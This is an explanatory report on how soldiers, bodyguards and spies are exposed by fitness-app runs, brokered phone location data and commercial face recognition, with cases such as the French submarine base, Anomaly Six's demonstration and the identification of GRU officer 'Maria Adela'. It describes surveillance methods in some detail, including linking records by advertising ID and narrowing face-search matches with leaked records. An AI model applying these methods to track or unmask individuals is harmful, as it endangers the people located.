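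Bodyguards' runs are especially revealing because some bodyguards travel ahead of the person they protect. In 2023 an agent went jogging from a hotel in San Francisco a few hours before President Biden arrived in the city for talks with China's leader. Anyone already watching the agent's account could have learned where Biden would stay. The journalists also worked out that President Macron had spent a weekend in Honfleur in 2021, on a private trip that was not on his official agenda.

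The method worked badly for some other leaders. The journalists told GIJN that the German chancellor has no isolated holiday home or training ground where bodyguards would be almost the only runners. Too few British and Turkish bodyguards used Strava, and Chinese bodyguards did not use it. As with the heatmap, people were easiest to find where hardly anyone else exercised.

The Secret Service replied that it banned personal devices on protective duty but did not ban agents from using social media in their own time. It said it saw no effect on its operations, and that public schedules regularly disclose where leaders will be. That is a reasonable point about summits, although a schedule may not include the hotel, but it does not apply to a private trip like Macron's. Macron's office said that the places where he stays are always secure and the risk was therefore "non-existent", but his chief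 of staff still asked the guards to stop using the app. Le Monde had also warned that someone could use the guards' homes and families to put pressure on them, which a secure hotel does not prevent.

Strava told Le Monde that it expected people in sensitive professions to use its privacy controls and limit what they posted, but not all of them did. In March 2025 the Canadian newspaper La Presse found out where Justin Trudeau, the former prime minister, had stayed while travelling. From 46 runs by one of his bodyguards, it also worked out what may have been his usual jogging route at his official residence. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Sweden has had similar trouble with its leaders' bodyguards.

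In January 2025 Le Monde reported on Strava use at the Île Longue, the base of France's four nuclear-armed submarines. More than 450 people had used the app there over ten years, many under their real names, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France* (2025). *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes face scanners at the base and checkpoints where staff hand in their phones, but the guards overlooked smartwatches. A watch can record a run without a connection and upload it after its owner has left the base.

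Gaps in the sailors' Strava activity suggested when they were at sea. NDTV's *Fitness App Leads To Massive Security Breach On French Nuclear Submarines* reports that one man ran on 3 February 2023 and did not record another activity until 25 March, and that two others had the same gap. An injury could explain one man's seven-week break, but a voyage is much more likely when three men from the same base stop and restart together. One of them also complained on Strava about getting back into sport after more than two and a half months on board. That is longer than the gap, so he may have meant another voyage.

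The French Navy acknowledged "a problematic situation" but denied that it was a major risk. Philippe Gosselin, a member of the French parliament, then sent the armed forces ministry a written question headed *Strava*. The ministry answered in March 2025 that submarines leave Brest on the surface and may be going out for a technical trial or an exercise instead of a patrol. By that account, the press had found at most the approximate date of a movement after it happened, and nothing about its purpose or route.

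The ministry was right that nobody can use missing runs to predict when a submarine will leave, but it understated what they could reveal afterwards. Someone watching these accounts in late February 2023 could have noticed that three regular runners had all stopped on the same day, and guessed that a submarine was still at sea. An observer might also learn from several years of such gaps how often the submarines go out and for how long. None of this would reveal where a submarine is under water, and keeping that secret is its main protection.

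GIJN and ASIS International both mention Strava in connection with the 2023 killing of a former Russian submarine commander, who was shot during one of his regular jogs. The commander, whom Ukraine accused of a missile attack on civilians, had a public Strava profile. A few hours after the murder, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence "liked" his latest run. The intelligence chief denied any involvement. The "like" proves that he could find the profile by then, but not that the killer had used it.

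### Defaults and individual discipline

The later cases showed that Strava could not have solved the problem by redrawing its heatmap, though in 2018 that could still have seemed enough. Polar and Untappd were different products, and on Strava the names came from users' profiles, even where someone had used the heatmap to decide where to look. All three services let a stranger pick a place, find people who had been there, and then see where else one of them had gone. Friends and training partners use the same links between people and places, so the companies could not remove them without spoiling part of the product.

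Opinions differ on how much blame the companies deserve. Sébastien Bourdon, one of the two Le Monde journalists, told GIJN that Strava's privacy settings were "actually quite good" and easy to reach, and that most of the people in the investigation were not using them. The Haaretz reporter, Omer Benjakob, thought many of the problems came from features that are fine for most people but cause trouble for someone like a president's bodyguard. Both may be right, but people who never change their settings are protected only if the default is private and the company applies it to existing accounts as well, which Polar had not done in 2017.

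Military rules were similarly weak because they depended on each person's behaviour. More than 2,000 people work at Île Longue. If 99 per cent of them obeyed a ban on recording their runs, about 20 would still break it, and Le Monde needed only three to infer a voyage. Training might reduce that number, but compliance would have to be almost perfect to hide a submarine's absence.

The French ministry told Gosselin that its rules were adequate and firmly applied. Local commanders check that people follow them and can punish those who don't, and serious cases can be prosecuted. But the newspaper Le Télégramme had reported on Strava users at the same base in 2018, seven years before Le Monde did. When a sailor's run revealed the position of a French aircraft carrier in 2026, the general staff again replied that the sailor had broken existing guidelines, according to Privacy Guides' *French Aircraft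 Carrier Located in Real Time Via Fitness App* (2026).

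## 2016–2022: Phone location data sold by the advertising industry

Many phone apps collect their users' locations without making it obvious, unlike Strava, where a sailor who records a run knows he is recording it. A weather app needs the phone's location to give a forecast, and a game may ask for it because advertisers pay more to reach people in a particular area. Companies then sell these location records, including those from soldiers' phones.

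### From an app to a buyer

Suppose an American soldier installs a free weather app and lets it use his location so he can get a local forecast. His coordinates can then leave the phone in two ways.

An app may contain a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that developers add to save work or earn money. The company that made the SDK can use it to collect data from every phone with the app. *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps* (Cox, 2020), an investigation for the technology site Motherboard, describes how X-Mode did this. X-Mode was a data broker, a company that collects, combines and resells data about people with whom it has no direct dealings. It paid developers according to how many users they had. An app with 50,000 daily users in the United States earned $1,500 a month, or three cents per user. About 400 apps contained X-Mode's SDK, including a step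 counter, a storm tracker and Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Motherboard monitored the traffic from Muslim Pro and saw the app sending X-Mode the phone's location and model, the time, and the name of the wifi network.

Advertising auctions can also expose a soldier's location. When an app has space for an advert, an exchange offers the space to many bidders at once. To help them decide how much to bid, it sends them details about the phone, known in the industry as bidstream data, which often include its location. Every bidder receives this data, even though only one gets to show an advert.

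A broker called Mobilewalla took advantage of this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Mobilewalla kept the information it received about phones when it bid on behalf of its clients (*Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, Federal Register, 2024). MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* adds that the company did this whether it won or lost the auction, and that auctions supplied 60 per cent of its location data between 2018 and June 2020. The exchanges' rules allowed bidders to use the data only for advertising, but according to FTC staff, experts had warned that few if any technical controls enforced such limits.

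Records from both SDKs and auctions can include the phone's advertising ID, which Wyden and Harrigan (2026), two members of Congress, describe as the main link between the two.

| Advertising ID | Source of the record | Time | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | SDK in a weather app | Monday, 2 a.m. | A house in an American town |
| A | Auction in a puzzle game | Monday, 10 a.m. | An army base nearby |
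| A | Auction in a dating app | A month later, 2 a.m. | An empty building abroad |

A different company might have collected each of these three records, and no record contains a name. A broker who buys all three can link them by their shared advertising ID and see where a soldier lives, works and has deployed. Without the ID, the last record shows only that somebody had a phone in an empty building. The soldier could prevent this link by resetting his ID before he left. But if the new ID appeared at the same house every night after he came home, a careful analyst could probably work out that both IDs belonged to the same phone.

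The records may change hands several times before anyone uses them. Motherboard's *Military Unit That Conducts Drone Strikes Bought Location Data From Ordinary Apps* describes one example. Predicio collected data from apps and was linked to the supply chain of Venntel, a contractor that sold location data to American government agencies. According to an internal government document, Venntel combined data from 80,000 apps, and another contractor, Babel Street, "basically re-hosts" Venntel's data at a higher price.

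Babel Street's customers used the data through a product called Locate X. A former employee told Cox that customers could draw a shape on a map, see the devices recorded inside it, and see where else any one of them had been. Strava's heatmap did not let users trace individual devices.

Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the data in a government database came from SDKs or auctions. EFF, an American digital rights group, points to direct evidence in one case. In a document obtained by the news site 404 Media, the US border agency acknowledges that location data it used for surveillance came from the process that selects targeted adverts.

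### Where consent is lost

The soldier in the example agreed to let a weather app use his location. Companies that later obtain the data rely on the app's privacy notice to cover everything done with it afterwards.

X-Mode told Motherboard that its contracts required apps to get their users' consent, and that it audited them. X-Mode had no technical way to stop an app that collected data without consent. Muslim Pro's privacy policy didn't mention X-Mode. A spirit-level app did display a notice saying that location data might be used for tailored adverts and for research about traffic and crowds. The app's developer hadn't noticed that X-Mode's customers included defence contractors, so the notice is unlikely to have mentioned them.

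The FTC later accused X-Mode of causing some of this confusion. According to a summary by CDT (2024), an American civil liberties group, the FTC's complaint alleges that X-Mode gave app publishers sample notices that did not mention government contractors working on national security. X-Mode allegedly knew about the omission, did not tell the apps to correct their notices, and continued to use their data.

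Asking for consent is even harder when advertising space is auctioned, because a user who reads the whole privacy policy still can't know which companies will keep their data after bidding and losing.

Even a senator's staff could be misled about who was collecting phone location data, so an ordinary user had little chance of finding out. Anomaly Six, a Virginia company that sold such data, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it put its own SDK into apps. Motherboard's *U.S. Special Operations Command Paid $500,000 to Secretive Location Data Firm* reports that the company later admitted it had no SDK in commercial use, and that confidential agreements with partners allowed it to "claim the SDK as our code".

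Better privacy notices wouldn't solve the military problem anyway, because a soldier can't give consent for everyone else at the base.

### The 2016 demonstration

American special forces learned early that commercial phone location data could expose military operations. In 2016 PlanetRisk, a US defence contractor, was developing software that used location data from weather, game and dating apps to track refugees travelling from Syria to Europe and the United States. The company hoped to sell the software to counterterrorism and intelligence officials. *The Ease of Tracking Mobile Phones of U.S. Soldiers in Hot Spots*, by Byron Tau in the Wall Street Journal, reported that PlanetRisk's employees discovered while working on a prototype that they could also track American military operations.

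A contractor took this discovery to Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees the most secretive American special forces. According to a letter to the Pentagon from Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress, the contractor showed that he could follow phones from US bases associated with special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria. The factory was reportedly a staging area for American special forces and their allies at the time.

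The location data was revealing because it showed the same phones at special operations bases in America and later in a derelict factory. The bases were publicly known, and a few phones seen only at the factory could have belonged to refugees or a local militia. But a phone that had recently been at one of the bases was very unlikely to belong to a Syrian refugee.

This exposure was more clearly inadvertent than any of the Strava cases, because the soldiers hadn't been trying to share anything. The order that the Pentagon issued two years later left most decisions about bases at home to local commanders. That was a weakness, because records from home had made the phones in Syria recognisable. A soldier who followed the order perfectly would have left no trail abroad, but if anyone had already identified his phone at an American base, a single mistake could have revealed his location.

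The public first learned of the briefing five years later, from Tau's 2021 article. His sources included former PlanetRisk employees, but the newspaper also tracked phones itself. According to Popular Science's *Smartphone location data still poses a real security risk for the military*, the newspaper started with phones at the cement factory and followed people who appeared to be American. The basic finding therefore doesn't depend entirely on the memories of the contractor and his colleagues.

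The contractor, Mike Yeagley, gave his own account to Wired in 2024. He is also a named source in *Means of Control*, Tau's book about the American government's use of commercial data. In *How US Intelligence Agencies Buy And Use Programmatic Data For Surveillance*, an interview with the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, Yeagley says he came from marketing and wanted to show that advertising data could do some of the work of expensive satellites. He had to overcome a belief among officials that information wasn't "real" intelligence unless someone had stolen, hacked or intercepted it.

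Yeagley says he told the companies selling the data that he would use it to detect audiences such as refugees, for humanitarian work and similar purposes. He did not tell them it was for the intelligence agencies or the military, so some of them may have known no more about its final use than the people whose phones produced it.

### The government as a customer

In 2021 Pentagon officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had policies to protect personnel from this threat. By then several parts of the American military were themselves buying location data.

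Special Operations Command bought additional licences for Locate X in April 2020. The licences and a text-analysis product together cost about $90,600. A spokesman told Cox that the software supported special forces missions overseas. Cox also found two defence contractors on an old list of X-Mode's customers. In September 2020 X-Mode's lawyers confirmed to Wyden's office that the company was selling data from phones in the United States to American military customers, through contractors it would not name. After Motherboard published the story, Muslim Pro announced that it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

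In March 2021, Motherboard found two more purchases. A wing of the Iowa Air National Guard that flies Reaper drones had paid just over $35,000 for a year of Locate X. The wing said the product would support missions overseas but did not say exactly how. In September 2020, the special operations command for Africa had paid Anomaly Six $589,500 for what the contract called a "Commercial Telemetry Feed". The military said this was a test of whether the service would work overseas, and that the test had finished.

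These contracts show that the military wanted the data, but not that it used the data to find or kill anyone. Cox wrote in 2020 that Motherboard knew of no specific military operation that had used this kind of app data. Yeagley later described in general terms how analysts had used such data to find safe houses.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, admitted searching for phones inside the United States without a warrant. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reports that the agency's memo to Senator Wyden was dated 15 January 2021. *The Intelligence Community and Open-Source Information in the Digital Age* (2021), by the American think tank FPRI, dates the first newspaper report to a week later, and Wyden (2024) wrote that he had revealed the purchases in 2021. The 2026 letter to the Pentagon dates the admission to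 2022, which is almost certainly a mistake, and it also puts Motherboard's report on the prayer app a year too late.

According to the memo, the DIA paid for another agency to buy the data, which arrived with American and foreign locations mixed. The DIA moved the American locations into a separate database, which its analysts could search only with approval from the DIA's leadership, lawyers and oversight office. They had received approval five times in two and a half years.

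The DIA argued that these searches were legal despite *Carpenter*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that generally requires the police to get a warrant for a person's location history from a phone company. It said that the decision concerned records about specific individuals, not data that anyone could buy in bulk, and pointed out that the court had expressly not considered national security. Mana Azarmi, a lawyer at CDT, replied that the court had left the question open and had not approved such searches.

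### Anomaly Six

In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Anomaly Six proposed a partnership to Zignal Labs, a company that monitored social media. The partnership would combine people's posts with the movements of their phones. Reporters obtained recordings of the pitch and described it in The Intercept's *American Phone-Tracking Firm Demo'd Surveillance Powers by Spying on CIA and NSA* (2022).

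To show what the software could do, the salesman drew boundaries on a map around the headquarters of the CIA and the NSA. The software displayed 183 phones that had been to both. He said a foreign intelligence officer would now have "183 start points". He chose one of the phones and followed it around the United States, to a training centre and airfield in Jordan, and back to a house in the United States. A button labelled "Regularity" had identified the likely home by analysing which places the phone visited most often. In The Intercept (2022), a podcast about the investigation, one of the reporters says the company also made clear how easy it would be to find the person's name in public records.

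A phone that has been to both headquarters could belong to a spy or to a contractor who repairs the lifts. A trip to a military site in Jordan makes an intelligence or defence job more likely. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't need to be right about all 183 phones, because it could look for those that had made similar trips and ignore the rest.

The salesman also demonstrated how one phone could lead to many others. A company had published a satellite photograph of an American aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean, with its position and the time. Anomaly Six's data contained a single phone at that place and time. The phone's location history led back to the carrier's home port, where the data showed many phones on and around the ship. The salesman claimed that Anomaly Six could now tell whenever the carrier deployed. One of the reporters explained on the podcast that if phones from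 the last voyage all start returning to the port, another deployment is probably close.

Some of the phones in port presumably belonged to dockyard workers, and most sailors' phones would not have sent a location from the open sea, but the method didn't require many phones. To defeat it, a navy would have had to stop almost every phone on board from producing a record. France had the same problem with runners at its submarine base.

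The Intercept couldn't verify Anomaly Six's claims, and the company's figures are inconsistent. Anomaly Six said it could track about 3 billion devices in real time, and that it received 2.5 trillion locations a year, with 30 to 60 per device each day. That is about 6.8 billion locations a day, from between 114 million and 228 million devices. On a typical day, the company would therefore have received locations from less than a tenth of the devices it claimed to track. Privacy researchers who spoke to The Intercept thought that the company's capabilities were plausible but that companies like this may exaggerate. The demonstration with the single phone is better evidence than the totals, although a salesman would be expected to choose an example that works.

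It is also unclear who was allowed to buy the data. *Collecting and Selling Mobile Phone Location Data* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a 2020 Wall Street Journal report that Anomaly Six sold data about American phones only to private clients. This rule offers soldiers and spies very little protection from foreign governments, though it might reassure Americans who fear surveillance by their own. A foreign intelligence service could set up a private company or pay one to act for it. Yeagley had obtained data for American intelligence by describing a humanitarian purpose, and there is no obvious reason a rival couldn't do the same. The Intercept's reporters asked Anomaly Six how it chose its clients and got no answer. Other brokers were even less selective, and in 2024 journalists used a free sample to follow phones from American bases in Germany.

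### Whether the government should buy the data

The best argument for buying location data is that it can provide intelligence that would otherwise be expensive or impossible to get. Yeagley describes militants who stopped using phones because they knew American agencies were listening. Their wives, children and drivers still had phones and tablets, so analysts followed those instead. When several devices that had been at a known safe house appeared together somewhere else, the analysts concluded it was another safe house. Yeagley says an agency could have spent millions on satellites and informants without discovering these places. No outside evidence confirms his account, but the reasoning is sound.

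Mississippi State University's *The Wall Street Journal Features Center for Cyber Innovation Research* (2020) describes a group of Americans that studied phone signals from military sites in Eastern Europe in 2019. They found 48 devices at a missile test site in northern Russia the day after a mysterious radiation spike there. They followed the devices afterwards and saw which other cities and military districts people from the site had visited. One phone was at a beach resort in Cuba for nine days.

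Supporters can also argue that if American agencies didn't buy the data, other countries still could, and the United States would lose a source of intelligence without making its own soldiers any safer. In 2020 Mark Tallman, an emergency management specialist at the Massachusetts Maritime Academy, told Cox that foreign countries were "almost certainly" exploiting similar sources already. He was giving his opinion and cited no particular case.

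The data is more useful to some countries than to others. The Anomaly Six salesman admitted that his company had much less information about phones in China, though he showed one location that he said came from a Chinese nuclear submarine. A market that covers Americans well and Chinese people badly probably helps China more than the United States. It is less clear whether Russia has the same advantage, since the company also claimed to follow Russian troops from the Ukrainian border back to their home base.

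Wyden and other critics object that the government's purchases support an industry that exposes government personnel. The 2026 letter accuses the Pentagon of encouraging the industry's growth, but it is hard to prove that military spending had this effect. The three military contracts that Motherboard found total about $715,000. X-Mode told CNN that it tracked 25 million devices in the United States each month, and paying developers for that many daily users at its advertised rate would have cost $750,000 a month. Secret contracts and indirect purchases, such as the DIA's, could have been much larger. But advertisers were already paying for apps to collect locations, and the auctions would have continued without any military customers.

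A more convincing objection is that buying the data gives the government a reason to keep quiet about it. Yeagley says such data becomes less valuable as the people being watched learn about it. A public warning to American soldiers about their weather apps would also have warned the people American agencies were tracking. There is no proof that this is why the 2016 briefing stayed secret for so long, but the Pentagon was slow to disclose related purchases. Wyden wrote in 2024 that it had taken him nearly three years to get permission to reveal that the NSA was buying records of Americans' internet use.

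Wyden also disputes that the purchases were lawful. He argues that, under the standard the FTC applied to X-Mode, companies must tell people that their data may go to government contractors for national security purposes, and get their consent. After seven years of investigating data brokers, he knew of no company that gave such a warning. If he is right, agencies have been buying data that the brokers had no right to sell. The FTC's complaint against X-Mode doesn't settle the matter, because it was an accusation and not a court judgment.

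Although they have criticized the government's purchases of location data, Wyden and Harrigan asked the Pentagon's inspector general in September 2026 to look for phones at American bases in the data the government already had. The armed services had by then disabled the advertising ID on government phones, and the two wanted to know whether the remaining records came from soldiers' and contractors' personal phones.

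## 2018–2025: Face recognition and officers working under false names

An intelligence officer can leave his phone at home, but his face can still be seen at borders, at work and in other people's photographs. Since 2018, journalists have used commercial face recognition to help identify Russian officers working under false names. In the best-documented case, the software returned hundreds of candidates, and the reporters needed leaked records to work out which one was the officer.

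### How face matching works

Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the software on many pictures of the same people until it usually produces similar lists for pictures of one person and different lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers rarely correspond to a recognizable feature, such as the width of a nose.

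Suppose the lists had only three numbers. An officer's passport photograph gives 0.61, 0.20 and 0.77. A friend's holiday picture of the officer gives 0.58, 0.24 and 0.75, and a stranger's portrait gives 0.10, 0.90 and 0.43. If each list is a point in space, the officer's two pictures are 0.05 apart, and the stranger's portrait is 0.93 from the passport photograph. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would match the officer's two pictures and reject the stranger's portrait. Whoever runs the system can raise the threshold to find more pictures of the officer, including old and blurred ones, but more strangers will then be matched by mistake.

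A face search engine compares one photograph with every face in a large collection, whereas a passport gate only checks the traveller's face against the one in the passport. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of search. In "identification", the software returns only the faces that pass a similarity threshold, which may be none. In "investigation", it applies no threshold and returns the closest faces it has, however poor the match, for a person to judge.

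### The arithmetic of false matches

At the default setting in NIST's test of one-to-one comparison, an algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. One mid-ranking algorithm still recognised about 99 per cent of the pairs of border photographs that showed the same person. That is a good result for a passport gate, where an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. A search compares one face with every face in a collection, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the collection.

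Collections of face photographs vary widely in size. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and then investigated an innocent person (epicenter.works, *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*). *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports NIST tests of search algorithms on 26.6 million photographs. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces, has more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review.

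| Collection | Faces to compare | False hits expected at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| A single passport | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Austrian police | 600,000 | 0.6 |
| NIST's main test in 2018 | 26.6 million | 27 |
| An imaginary search engine | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Clearview | 60 billion | 60,000 |

The error rate is only an illustration. A company with a huge collection can use a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more true matches. False matches also come mostly from people who resemble the person in the photograph, such as relatives, and one lookalike may account for dozens of pictures. A company's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy". That figure cannot mean that 0.5% of strangers are wrongly matched, because a search of a billion faces would then return five million of them.

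Researchers have to use other facts to narrow the field. If one person in 500 has a recorded connection with a military intelligence agency, about two of the 1,000 strangers from the imaginary search engine will have one by chance. If one person in 100 also vanished from public records during the years when the officer was abroad, the expected number of strangers who pass both tests is 0.02. Someone who passes both is therefore probably the officer, provided that the two facts are unrelated. The researchers must also have chosen their tests in advance, because anyone who studies 1,000 strangers for long enough will find a few with suggestive coincidences.

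Investigators sometimes do too little to check face recognition matches. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

### Identifying Russian officers

In an update to *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019), a Bellingcat writer reports that the group had used the Russian face search site FindClone "quite a bit" and that it had helped break open a case that had been stuck for a long time. FindClone gives users the matching person's online profile, so it can supply a name as well as a picture. GIJN also credits face recognition with helping Bellingcat identify separatists linked to the shooting down of Flight MH17, a Malaysian airliner, over Ukraine in 2014.

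In another case, Bellingcat linked the 2015 attempted murder of the Bulgarian arms dealer Emilian Gebrev to Unit 29155, a secret part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Is Human Intelligence Still Possible in the Digital Age?*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, credits face recognition with connecting one of the unit's officers to the false name he had used.

Face recognition's contribution is much clearer in the 2022 identification of "Maria Adela". The GRU officer using that name lived in Europe for about ten years as a jewellery designer born in Peru. She settled in Naples, where NATO has a command centre, and became secretary of a charity club that NATO officers had founded. *Gentlemen prefer brunettes*, a joint investigation by the Russian news outlet The Insider, Bellingcat and two other publications, found that she befriended many officers but did not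 establish whether she ever entered the NATO base.

Face recognition played no part in ending her mission. On 14 September 2018, The Insider and Bellingcat published an article about two GRU officers suspected of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The article pointed out that the GRU had given its officers passports with consecutive numbers. Maria Adela's passport number differed from theirs only in the last digit. The day after the article appeared, she bought a one-way ticket to Moscow.

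Reporters noticed her three years later, when they found that the name on a passport numbered in the GRU's range appeared in no other Russian database. They ran a face search on the Russian passport database to find her real name. It returned hundreds of possible matches, none of them close, and the reporters checked them one by one. That result is not surprising, because at a false match rate of one in a million, searching a population the size of Russia's would return about 145 false matches.

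One candidate was a woman born in 1982. The reporters used a tool from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to compare her old passport photograph with two pictures of Maria Adela, and it gave a score of less than 35 per cent. They thought the photograph's age might explain the low score. That is plausible, but it also means the face match alone was not enough to justify naming anyone.

The candidate's records were more persuasive. She had left no trace in Moscow before 2018, but many from that November, two months after Maria Adela's flight. Old regional databases led to her father, a decorated military man who had served in Iraq, Angola and Syria. Leaked records from a food delivery service suggested that she now worked at the state pension fund, though her flat was far beyond the means of most of its employees. Some of the other evidence was weak because it would presumably fit many people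 in Moscow. Maria Adela had an Audi and a cat, and the candidate bought an Audi and followed a page run by a vet.

The reporters then obtained the candidate's driving licence photograph from 2021, and this time the faces matched convincingly. They were now comparing only two faces, so a lookalike was much less likely to mislead them than in a search of many faces. Some risk remained, because a woman found through a face search is more likely than a random stranger to resemble Maria Adela. But a lookalike would also have had to first appear in Moscow's records at the right time. CEPA, an American think tank, attributes the identification chiefly to public information and leaked databases.

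The exposure was therefore only partly inadvertent. Microsoft's tool worked as designed, and so did the social media sites that kept Maria Adela's pictures. The databases leaked because of security failures, and the GRU itself made the mistake in numbering the passports.

### Clearview and PimEyes

The search that found a possible match for Maria Adela required access to a country's passport files, whereas Clearview and PimEyes built their collections from pictures anyone could see.

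Clearview copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and stores a list of numbers for each face with a link to the page where it found the picture. As Judge Hamilton explains in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by an American appeals court, a search returns other pictures of the same person. The pages they come from can reveal the person's name, friends, religion and politics. The people suing Clearview did not allege that it had hacked anything. Aggregating public pictures in this way can expose even an officer who has never posted one, because the officer may appear in a cousin's online wedding album or on a school website.

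After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Clearview gave Ukraine's government free access to its face recognition tool. Among other uses, Ukrainian officials identified dead Russian soldiers with it and told some of their families. The company said its collection included more than two billion pictures from VKontakte, a Russian social network. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching those pictures would return about 2,000 false matches, so without further checks officials could easily have told the wrong family. The same search could identify a captured officer who was carrying false papers.

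Clearview originally had private customers too. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred it from giving private parties access unless it complied with a strict Illinois law on biometric data, and required it to offer people in Illinois a way to opt out. Hamilton writes that its customers are now only federal and state agencies and their contractors, but this leaves out its work for foreign states, which is at issue in a British case.

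A settlement in a separate American class action would have given the people in Clearview's collection a payment equivalent to a 23 per cent stake in the company, without putting any new limits on its searches. The appeals court rejected the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had represented the people who would get the least from it. The court did not object to the lack of limits, so a new settlement may not include any either.

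European regulators have gone further but have struggled to enforce their decisions. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2022 the British regulator, the ICO, fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice for scraping pictures of UK residents, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power over Clearview, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The higher tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

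Clearview took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case over three days in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview also argues that British law does not cover its work for foreign states, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The charity Privacy International replied that only the states can claim such an exemption. If Clearview wins on this point, the regulator could do little about a company that searched for British faces on behalf of a foreign security service.

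PimEyes sells face searches to anyone. It advertises them as a way for people to find pictures of themselves, but they work just as well with a picture of someone else. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, reports that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month and allows up to 75 searches a day, which works out to about 1.5 cents per search for a customer who uses them all.

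Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. Köver thinks PimEyes very probably relies on the prohibited technology. Germany did not appoint an authority to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026. By October, that authority had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating. Even perfect enforcement would protect officers only from the public and commercial customers, because a foreign intelligence service could still build its own face database.

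Finding the right person in a list of lookalikes may also come to take less work. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates. The Maria Adela team had to check hundreds of candidates by hand. If software could do that work reliably, a long list of lookalikes would give an officer much less protection.

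### Why a false name is harder to keep up

A spy's false identity, or "legend", used to depend mainly on documents and a good memory. Now it must also match records that other people keep. An officer's old photographs stay online under his real name, and he may not know they exist. Deleting his own accounts doesn't remove photographs that friends have posted or companies have copied.

Border checks can also expose officers who use false names. According to Grey Dynamics, an officer traditionally used only one false name in each country but could use another elsewhere. If several countries record and share travellers' faces and fingerprints, the two names will appear together. Grey Dynamics suggests that the rule is becoming one false name per group of countries. An officer who visited one of those countries as a student, years before joining an intelligence agency, may already have a record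 there under his real name. Governments run these border systems, which don't depend on commercial products such as Clearview.

An officer who leaves very few traces looks suspicious for that reason. *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide*, a July 2025 newspaper column reposted by the site Station HYPO, describes a network of CIA informants in the Middle East. The agency gave them phones and told them to switch them on only to send messages. The local security service found the network by writing software to look for rarely used phones. Italian police had noticed the CIA's SIM cards in Milan for a similar reason. Reporters became interested in Maria Adela because she had left almost no traces in Russia, though she had left plenty in Europe.

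Her case also shows that a false identity can last for years after evidence against it is published. In 2005 she applied for Peruvian citizenship with a certificate of a 1978 baptism, from a church founded in 1987. The Peruvian authorities spotted the forgery and made it public in 2006. The GRU kept using the name, and she lived under it in Europe for years. The evidence was on a little-visited website, and apparently nobody who met her thought to look.

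### What intelligence agencies have changed

Officials agree that working under a false name has become harder. The BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief* covers Richard Moore's first major speech as head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, and explains that biometrics and face recognition have made false identities much harder to use in hostile countries. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by 9to5Mac, William Burns, then director of the CIA, had a similar view and also blamed phones, cameras and "digital dust", the scattered records that nearly everyone leaves behind. American agencies call the whole problem "ubiquitous technical surveillance", and the US Justice Department audited the FBI's response to it in 2025.

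They are less specific about what they have done. C4ISRNET's *CIA rethinks how to protect operatives' digital lives* (2018) reports that Dawn Meyerriecks, a senior CIA technologist, compared an officer abroad to a bomber that other aircraft protect on its way to a target, and wanted to give officers the same kind of support. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) that the agency needed more recruits with technical backgrounds. In a speech in September 2025, Moore said that MI6 had to extend its technology partnerships to keep its agents' identities secret.

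Criminal Legal News, an American legal magazine, describes more practical changes. Some officers are expected to work under their real names, in jobs with no obvious connection to the government, so that a face search finds the name they already use. They have to keep up the role all the time, and the method fails if anything online connects them to an intelligence agency. Others work in teams, with colleagues elsewhere who steer the officer on the street away from cameras.

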